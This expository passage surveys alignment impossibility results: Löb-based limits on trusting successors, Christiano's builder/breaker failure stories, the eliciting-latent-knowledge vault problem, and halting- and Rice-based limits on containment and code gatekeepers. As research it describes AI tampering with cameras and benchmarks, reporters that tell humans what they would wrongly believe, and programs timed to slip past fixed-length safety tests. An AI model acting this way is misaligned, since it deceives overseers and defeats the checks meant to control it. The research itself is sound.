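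The agent knows that it will later choose whatever its decision procedure rates highest, but not what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that it has no reason to fix a particular later choice now. Each self-modification may change only one later choice and may not trigger further modifications, which excludes the extensive rewriting that made successors a concern. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could fix now. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

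An informal follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by a small amount ε. The error doesn't grow in the proof, so the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. This means the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, but it doesn't show that a realistic agent could make ε small. Logical induction doesn't yet solve this problem either. Demski and colleagues report that it does not support a suitable version of their decision theory, partly because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

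### What remains when the agent does not need proof

The problem with Löb's theorem does not depend on unlimited computing power. Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives it from weaker assumptions. That paper uses the theorem to show that two programs can cooperate when each reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. When two copies of such a program meet, a proof that they will cooperate would make both do so. The statement "they cooperate" therefore satisfies □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. If the limit on proof length is high enough, both copies find a proof and cooperate.

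The same theorem stops an agent from approving its successor. The difference is that finding a proof of cooperation causes cooperation, whereas finding a proof that an action is safe does not make it safe.

The demand for proof causes the problem. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objected that recent progress in AI had come from moving from logic to statistical learning. He also called logical certainty an illusion, since even a proof-based agent must assume a probability distribution over its possible environments. He was right that the result is limited. A system that acts on learned estimates is outside the solution class, so Löb's theorem does not stop it from building an equally capable successor.

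There is still a case for requiring proof. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, about a thousand rewrites will corrupt them. Estimates would have to be extraordinarily reliable to replace proofs safely. However, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that requiring proof also excludes good updates. A checker that accepts an update only with a proof of improvement, in a fixed and sound proof system, never accepts a bad update but fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

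Löb's theorem explains why trust fails completely between proof-based agents with equal axioms. Other agents also have to judge successors whose decisions they can't foresee, but nobody has proved that they can't do this well enough. Recent work mostly lowers the requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. A survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists as an open question whether goals and constraints would persist when language-model systems revise their own improvement process over many updates.

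Approximate checks can go wrong over many updates even if no program refers to itself or tries to deceive anyone. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of programs. With 20 tasks, the original program solves all of them, but too slowly to score on a timed test. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and lose the ability to solve another. After ten updates, its score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The checker approves every update because it counts only answers given within the time limit. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, but nobody knows how much damage could build up between such tests if the system adapted to their schedule.

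## Looking for counterexamples before there is a theorem

Löb's theorem applies to agents with exactly specified reasoning. Most AI systems are now trained, and nobody can say precisely what a trained network has learned. A theorist who wants to rule out training methods therefore has to start with something less formal than a proof. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, described one approach in *My research methodology* (2021).

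Christiano wanted to avoid what he called "egregiously misaligned" AI systems, which strategically deceive people and resist correction. Whether a training method produces such a system usually depends on what neural networks happen to learn, so he looked for a method that would work whatever they learned. He proposed a training algorithm and tried to tell a plausible story in which it produced a deceptive system. If he found one, he revised or replaced the algorithm and tried again. He also rejected algorithms that would be much more expensive or less useful than unsafe AI, since developers would have a strong incentive to use the unsafe kind.

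An algorithm with no plausible failure story must meet a much higher standard than one that usually works, but Christiano thought searching for one might be easier. Researchers can invent failure stories quickly, and if a method is supposed to work in every case, they can test it on extreme toy cases that are simple to reason about.

### Three algorithms and their failure stories

Christiano's first example uses human feedback. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show if the AI takes particular actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans that would score well. In the failure story, the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Under some plans, the AI gains influence in ways the raters can't see and uses it to make the cameras show false scenes. These can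 look better than anything that could really happen, so the search selects one of these plans. Christiano thought this fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and its plausibility was enough for him to reject the algorithm.

He checked whether a story was plausible by adding detail, since the details of an incoherent story should eventually contradict each other. For instance, an AI designing a computing cluster might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, use an innocent-looking email to enlist an outside attacker, and corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

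The second example, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants, which developers train by splitting hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. An assistant might point out a consequence of a plan that the raters had missed. In the failure story, the AI finds its model of physics by searching through an enormous number of candidates, and nobody can split that search into pieces for assistants. The model predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions are so commercially valuable that people who refuse to use the model can't compete. But its users can't see the off-camera predictions, so they can't tell whether a plan involves a hidden computer that corrupts the cameras.

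Imitative generalisation, the third example, searches for a model that people can understand and use to predict the same videos, in the hope that they can also use it to detect tampering. Christiano imagined that the best such model describes the world atom by atom, and that a simple procedure reads the video data off the simulated atoms. Facts that connect the atoms to people, cameras and diamonds would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so a search for simple and accurate models would leave them out.

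This story turned out to be impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it can't simulate itself in that much detail. Any real AI must reason about some things in rough, high-level terms. But Christiano could repair the story. An AI might use high-level terms where it has to and still rely on a model that is lower-level than people are used to, or alien to them. Again, nothing would lead the search to include the facts that people need. He concluded that this could probably happen, and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

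When a story contradicts a fact about the world that researchers are willing to rely on, they can add the fact as an explicit assumption and discard every story that violates it. In terms of the three conditions for applying an impossibility result, this removes situations that can't occur in the real world.

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. If he ran out of strategies, he planned to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He also counted this as success, because it could reveal the basic difficulty or show what any workable method would have to assume. Even a strategy with no plausible failure story would not come with a proof of safety. He expected at best some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break them.

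### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made the camera problem precise enough to study by itself. It describes an AI that protects a diamond by operating a complicated vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or rig the camera. The predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if its calculations take the tampering into account, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside it. The problem is how to extract that information.

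The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train it on easy cases, where they know the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in hard cases.

To see whether this works, Christiano and colleagues assumed that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The two nets can have different variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor has one for what occupies each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

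- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It checks which points contain diamond and reports whether they are in the room.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers differ from the answers people have supplied. For a reporter f, training cases x₁, …, xₙ and supplied answers y₁, …, yₙ, the loss is

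L(f) = ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ),

where ℓ measures the error on one case. In every training case, what people believe is true, so the translator T and the simulator H give the same answers. Therefore L(T) = L(H), whatever ℓ is. The reporters differ only when tampering would fool people, and nobody can supply reliable answers for those cases. More easy cases don't help. If people make occasional mistakes, the simulator even gets the lower loss, because it makes the same mistakes.

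This is a small impossibility result. The solution class is every way of scoring a reporter by its answers to questions people can already answer, and the requirement is to score the translator above the simulator. The result doesn't show that training would produce the simulator. The training procedure may favour one of the two for reasons unrelated to the loss, and Christiano and colleagues did not know which it would find.

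### Three fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues organised the search for a better training strategy as a game. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it might produce a bad reporter. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the situation is inconsistent. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely, but the AI must understand the question, have the information needed to answer it, and still give an unambiguously wrong answer.

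One proposal was to get better data by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the answers. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software weaknesses, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 will notice nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer, while the translator will give the right one.

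The breaker replied with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. The translator no longer has an advantage in any training case. But the simulated observer still has only human concepts. If the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors unknown to people, this reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

Another proposal was to prefer simpler reporters, since the simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor describes the world in terms of physical fields, counting the people in a room means translating from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies. Let h be the complexity of the simulator, which depends only on the human model, and t(n) the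 complexity of the translator for a predictor of size n. Once t(n) exceeds h, a preference for simplicity selects the simulator. The physical world has finite complexity, so t(n) can't grow forever in this example, but the counterexample only requires it to exceed h.

The builder could also penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor may compute that a robber takes the diamond well before it computes what the camera will show afterwards. The translator can answer from the earlier stage, but the simulator needs the predicted footage.

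Here the breaker imagined a robber who rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and then steals it only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, it has enough information to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it establishes that either the diamond is safe or people will think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it.

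Other proposals were harder to refute. For example, the builder could penalise slow reporters, because the simulator has to carry out the reasoning in the human model, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The counterexample to this proposal works only if the reasoning needed in training is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

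### Why a row of counterexamples is weaker than a theorem

Counterexamples to several proposed solutions don't show that the next one will fail, whereas an impossibility result covers the whole class. A good breaker tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, but a list of families might leave out some training methods. To prove that no training method works, researchers would also need to define what it means for a network to "know" something, and Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition.

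The individual counterexamples are also less certain than those in a mathematical proof. A theorist can specify every vertex and edge of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but Christiano acknowledged that nobody can specify a story about the world so completely. A story may also turn out to be impossible, like the one about atoms. He compared the situation to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

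After the proposals failed, Christiano and colleagues still thought the problem might be solvable. They thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured a fundamental difficulty, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

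### Probabilities, likely systems and experiments

Researchers can also play the game without requiring a plan to work in the worst case, as Abram Demski explains in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The builder argues that the plan will probably work and states the assumptions behind that claim. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but both sides have to ask how probable each one is.

Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be a catastrophe, but with a billion coins it is negligible. An improbable counterexample can still matter if it suggests many others like it, because their combined probability may be too high to ignore.

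Demski also warned readers not to mistake the breaker's stories for predictions. The feedback people use to train an AI fits both the lesson they intend and the goal of getting good feedback by any means. The human simulator is an example of the second. Researchers who raise this possibility mean that the feedback can't rule it out, and they may have no view on how often it would happen.

Critics of the worst-case approach say its stories describe systems nobody will build. Christiano agreed that a real network would not literally simulate physics or deduce everything from a list of axioms. But he expected powerful models to take many steps that resemble deduction or physical modelling, and he knew of no alignment scheme that worked *because* a model was complicated. A messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but also more likely to have one they can't. This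 reply is convincing for schemes that have to deal with every part of a network. It is less so for the two reporters with equal loss, because the result in that case depends on which of them real training tends to find.

A commenter writing as TurnTrout made a similar objection to Demski. Suppose developers take a network that has learned to imitate people and reward it for approaching diamonds. The reward might attach to the network's concept of a diamond or to its concept of the training process. TurnTrout thought that breakers too often conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work, instead of asking which training conditions lead to which result. Researchers who keep designing around speculative dangers can abandon the most promising solution and end up working on an odd part of the problem.

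Demski replied that the builder is free to make these arguments, and that a counterexample should lower confidence in a proposal without eliminating it. TurnTrout accepted that his complaint was about how he remembered people playing the game, rather than about the game itself. They still disagreed about networks. Demski suspected that a large enough network already contains the beginnings of both the wanted and the unwanted goal, so training has to separate them. TurnTrout answered that this argument would count against every loss function, including a perfect one.

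How hard each standard is to meet depends on what counts as plausible. A commenter on Christiano's essay observed that his method becomes ordinary paranoia under a loose definition of "plausible" and an analysis of the typical case under a strict one. Christiano didn't think he needed to draw a firm line. He wanted the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible as the work went on.

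TurnTrout also thought that experiments could settle much of this uncertainty. Demski considered experiments a legitimate move in the game, but he doubted that results from current systems would carry over to far more capable ones. Christiano and colleagues shared this worry, since a method that relies on people catching an AI's tricks could work in every test and then fail soon after the AI surpasses people. They also pointed out that theorists can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

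Experiments are still necessary. Christiano recommended doing theoretical and empirical work in parallel, and gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. EleutherAI, a research organisation, took up the problem in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project, which studies the information inside trained models. Evidence from real systems has also made one of the stories more plausible. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that models trained with penalties for bad behaviour might keep seeking reward and simply try harder to avoid the penalties, and that recent years had made this look more likely.

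### From failure stories to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to estimating how often a network will do something without relying on tests of its behaviour. *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the advantage with an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so researchers would need roughly 10¹⁸ random tests to measure it directly. If they know the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million tests.

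ARC's estimates rest on heuristic arguments, which are quantitative approximations without a full proof. They typically treat quantities as independent until someone identifies a connection. For example, a rough argument might put a network's average output over 2ⁿ possible inputs at 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. ARC's kind of estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it uses the observed outputs for the tested inputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. It would return 1 only if given an explanation of why the output is always 1. This requirement is useful if a system might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

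The conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator be at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same time. Sampling by averaging 1/ε² random tests gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's first statement of the principle had a counterexample, because the explanation could contain the answer. The revised version tests the estimator on randomly chosen cases, so a short explanation can't list all the answers. The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure, but ARC has no formal definition of the term.

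In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported a method that competes with sampling at estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. It extended the method to some other random problems, including how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for simple neural networks with random weights. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer transforms it, without running any input through the network. At each layer it tracks the averages of the layer's values, how those values vary together, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve.

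For networks of fixed depth and width n, Wu and colleagues proved that this method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a fairly small target error. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve on the algorithms.

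These results describe typical untrained networks, and a network that training has made deceptive would not be at all typical. ARC hopes to handle trained networks by giving the estimator a description of the structure that training has added. But Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

Scrambled code may also be a worst-case barrier to analyzing networks. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with feasible computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of the finished network could succeed. ARC therefore plans to use a different class of solution, one that watches the network during training and records each piece of structure as it forms.

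The original vault problem is still open. If researchers understood why the predictor normally forecasts a picture of a diamond, they might be able to detect when it forecasts the same picture for a different reason, such as a rigged camera. According to Winer, nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining how networks succeed.

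Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. He wrote that its plan bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He considered the first bet very likely to be right and the second less than 50% likely. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thought that if the plan was going to fail, ARC might well find out within 6–12 months. He also wrote that he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work.

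## Proofs that no checker can judge every program

Christiano's breakers had to invent a new failure story for each kind of training method. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, has a single construction that defeats every possible checker. In these proofs, a checker is a program that reads another program's code and judges whether that program meets a requirement.

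### From halting to harm

Suppose someone has written a checker D that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program will stop on that input. We can use D to write a program, G. Given the code of some program, G runs D to check whether that program stops when its input is its own code. G then loops forever if D reports that the program stops, and stops if D reports that the program runs forever.

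When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if D reports that it will stop, and stops if D reports that it will run forever. D is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

If a program stops, we can confirm this by running it and waiting. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If one could, we could run it alongside the program itself until one of the two gave us the answer. We would then have built D, which is impossible.

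In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used a reduction from the halting problem to prove a result about AI. They assumed, in the designers' favour, that harm has been defined precisely enough to program with. For any program T and input I, they constructed a program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. Running T in isolation hurts nobody, so the combined program does harm if and only if T stops on I. A perfect harm detector could therefore be used to decide whether any given program stops on a given input, which is impossible.

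"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment as a strategy that blocks a program when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. This requires a perfect harm detector, which is impossible, so containment is impossible too. A strategy that blocks every program never lets any harm through, but it doesn't meet the definition because it also blocks harmless programs. So the proof rules out sorting all programs perfectly, but leaves open whether an overcautious strategy could be both safe and useful.

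To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful instruction. A system can meet both conditions and still be easy to judge. For example, an interpreter that runs any code but skips the harmful instruction can perform any calculation and never does harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence that keeps learning, but say that computability theory can't settle the question.

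### Rice's theorem

Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable, not just harm. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The standard proof, which appears in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), generalises the harm construction:

1. Take a program that runs forever without doing anything, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Some other program, q, has it.
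2. Given any program T and input I, write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then behaves exactly like q.
3. If T stops on I, the new program behaves like q and has the property. If T never stops, the new program never does anything and lacks it.
4. A checker for the property could therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem covers questions such as whether a program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs always do the same thing. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a particular instruction, and these are often easy to answer.

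An AI agent exchanges observations and actions with its surroundings, whereas the programs in the proof take one input and run. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows that this difference doesn't matter if a computer can simulate the surroundings, because the agent and its surroundings then form one larger program to which Rice's theorem applies. That program takes a task and a list of random numbers and produces a history of everything that happened.

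To illustrate how hard undecidable questions are in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. Among very simple machines with five internal states, the record holder stops after 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the others ever stop. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024, using methods designed for particular families of machine. But the record for six states was already over 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps by 2010, and no single method will work for every size.

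### What finite evidence can confirm

Rice's theorem implies that no checker can get every "yes" and every "no" right. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks which of the two answers causes the problem. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code, and has no time limit. It has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check.

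A set of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the set and never confirms one outside it. Pérez-Acle proves that rulebooks with certificates can describe exactly the confirmable sets, then examines three rules.

| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
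| Confidentiality: publish the same output whichever of two values a secret has | No | No |
| Responsiveness: eventually answer every input | No | No |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it performs the forbidden operation. Confirming that a program is safe is harder. For example, a program might run some calculation and perform the forbidden operation if the calculation finishes. That program is safe only if the calculation never finishes, and no procedure can confirm that in every case.

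A gatekeeper can't always confirm that a program keeps a secret, or that it leaks one. A program that publishes the secret after a calculation finishes is compliant only if the calculation runs forever, which the gatekeeper can't always confirm. Another program might publish 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but only after the calculation finishes if the secret is 1. If the calculation runs forever, this program publishes 0 for the first secret and nothing for the second, which reveals the secret. The gatekeeper can't always confirm this leak, because however long it waits, the missing 0 could still appear.

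The argument for responsiveness is similar. If a program answers only after a calculation finishes, then to confirm a violation, the gatekeeper would have to confirm that the calculation runs forever. Confirming compliance raises the same problem for a program that receives a number *n*, runs the calculation for *n* steps, and answers only if the calculation hasn't finished by then. This program answers every input only if the calculation never finishes.

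A program that looks less contrived can be just as hard to judge. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. It is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify the program, even though it is short and readable. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, the Goldbach program passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

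A rulebook is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program. Every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Such a certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound rulebook can't contain one. The search never ends, and the program never does anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of four sound checkers, and no checker certified the program written against it.

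In general, certificates can confirm that a program meets a requirement about its visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour can prove it, whatever the program does later. Such a record can prove that a program published a signed statement before acting, but not that it will never do something or will always eventually do it. A rule-writer can sometimes replace a requirement that can't be confirmed with one that can, but a program that publishes a signed statement may still do harm afterwards.

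### Deadlines and finite memory

Real programs don't run forever. If the question is only whether a program will break a rule within T steps, it is decidable, because a gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sealed environment. A checker that got the answer faster by reading the code would be more useful, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this correctly for every program.

The proof uses a program *d* that runs the checker on *d*'s own code. If the verdict is "safe", *d* performs the forbidden operation, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. Suppose the checker takes *t* steps to judge *d*. Running the checker inside another program adds overhead, so *d* has the verdict after about *ct* steps, where *c* is a constant. If *ct* is less than the deadline T, *d* can act in time to make the verdict wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore take at least about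 T/*c* steps on this program. The program is short because the only part that grows with the deadline is the number T, and doubling T adds just one binary digit.

Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right about every program written against it. The other seven were faster, and each was wrong at every deadline about the program written against it. A trained model that reviews code quickly is also a fast checker, so it must misjudge or decline to judge some program.

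Finite memory also makes it possible to decide whether a program stops. The halting proof allows unlimited time and memory for both the checker and the programs it judges, so its setting is no easier for the checker than reality. On a real computer with *m* bits of memory, a program can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker can therefore find out whether the program stops by running it for 2ᵐ steps.

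Nobody could check every possible state of a program in practice. A program with only 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. By the same argument as for deadlines, any always-correct checker needs roughly 2ᵐ steps on some programs with m bits of memory, and about as much memory as the programs it judges.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies this point to neural networks. A language model with a fixed limit on input length and finite numerical precision can't run arbitrary programs, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The relevant result is that verifying neural networks is NP-hard. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

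The difficulty is that these units can do logic. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then

- "*x* and *y*" is ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1),
- "*x* or *y*" is 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), and
- "not *x*" is 1 − *x*.

Someone can therefore build a network that outputs 1 if its input solves a given logic puzzle and 0 if it doesn't. To verify that the network never outputs 1, a checker has to show that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody knows a fast way to show this for every such puzzle, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

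Agarwal concludes that no verifier can approve only aligned systems, reject only misaligned ones, and always finish in a practical amount of time. For ReLU networks, this follows from the hardness result, assuming that no fast method for such puzzles exists. Agarwal also gives a separate argument from finite queries. Existing tools each lack one of these properties. Reluplex and Marabou give exact answers but can take exponentially long. α-β-CROWN runs quickly and never wrongly approves a network, but it covers only a limited region of inputs.

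Like the theorems about programs, this is a worst-case result. It shows that some networks are hard to verify, but not that any particular language model is one of them. It also assumes that someone can write down what the network must never do, which is an unsolved problem for most kinds of harm.

### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each one for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had done nothing forbidden.

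Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and at every length, at least half of those had broken the rule by step 6. An 8-step test wrongly approved none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24. For programs with 24 instructions, the figure fell to 2.9% with a 16-step test and 0.2% with a 32-step test. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

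Longer tests did not help as much with confidentiality. With 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and extending it to 4,096 steps did not lower these rates. In all 5,434 wrongful rejections that remained at 4,096 steps, the program published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

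Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The safety figures support this but have two limitations. He left out of the error counts any program whose compliance he couldn't determine, and those are the programs most likely to be hard to judge. Random strings of instructions are also a poor model of code that an AI system writes for a purpose, and he warns that a different distribution of programs would give different rates.

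A hostile programmer can easily beat a fixed test. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number *k* and performs the forbidden operation at step 2*k* + 3. With *k* = 63, that happens at step 129, so the program passes the 128-step test that caught every unsafe program in the random sample. The simulations are therefore reassuring about accidentally unsafe code, but not about an AI system trying to get harmful code past a test it knows about.

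### Accepting only programs that can be checked

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Let P be the set of programs that comply with the rules, and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to let through. It needs only a list A that lies between them:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A suitable list contains only compliant programs and includes every program the gatekeeper must admit. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet these demands if and only if there is a suitable list for which an algorithm can decide whether any given program is on it. If the gatekeeper may never reach a decision on some programs, it is enough to have a suitable list for which an algorithm can confirm every program that is on it, even if the algorithm never gives an answer for some programs that are not.

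Several existing systems work this way. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, programmers supply a proof with each program, and the computer only has to check the proof.

But the gatekeeper also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete sets of tiny machines, using a list of those that contain no forbidden operation. The list included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated list can include more safe programs, but no list will include them all. People who need a program that isn't on the list may be tempted to run it anyway.

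Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest that designers build AI systems from a few components they have proved to be aligned, combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. This produces infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it is aligned. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued for a similar approach.

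Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this option for superintelligence. They argued that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, while a system that helps with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. The general language is not really an obstacle, since people already write provably correct programs in such languages. The sensors and the world are a more serious obstacle, because a proof about the system's effects also requires an accurate model of its surroundings. Current language models also get most of their abilities from training, and nobody knows how to build an equally capable system from proven parts.

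### Requiring programs to stop

Melo and colleagues also propose that every AI system should be guaranteed to stop. A standard neural network already meets this condition because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a checker can try all 2ᴸ of them and judge each output. For 100-bit inputs, about a dozen characters of text, checking them all would take roughly 40 trillion years at a billion inputs per second. They therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it and replacing any that fails with a harmless default.

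This filter works for any system that stops, and its guarantee is as good as the judge that evaluates the outputs. It requires extra computation and replaces some answers with the default. Someone also has to write the judge, which must recognise a harmful output before anyone acts on it. Melo and colleagues assume such a judge exists and regard defining it as the main practical difficulty.

Agents make it harder to guarantee that a system stops. Developers stop a language model after a fixed number of words, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and the outer loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state. They also describe a reward that shrinks over time, so the agent gains less by continuing. The counter is more reliable, because the reward works only if the agent pursues it. With either method, people can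 no longer run an agent indefinitely, and the agent can still do harm before it stops or leave something harmful running elsewhere.

Melo and colleagues write that once halting is decidable, other properties such as alignment become decidable too. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, as in their example, but not in general, as one of Pérez-Acle's constructions shows. Take any calculation, and write a program that receives a number *n*, outputs 1 if the calculation finishes within *n* steps, and outputs 0 otherwise. This program stops on every input. But it always outputs 0 exactly when the calculation never finishes, so no checker can decide for every such program whether it always outputs 0.

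### Checking a limited stretch of time

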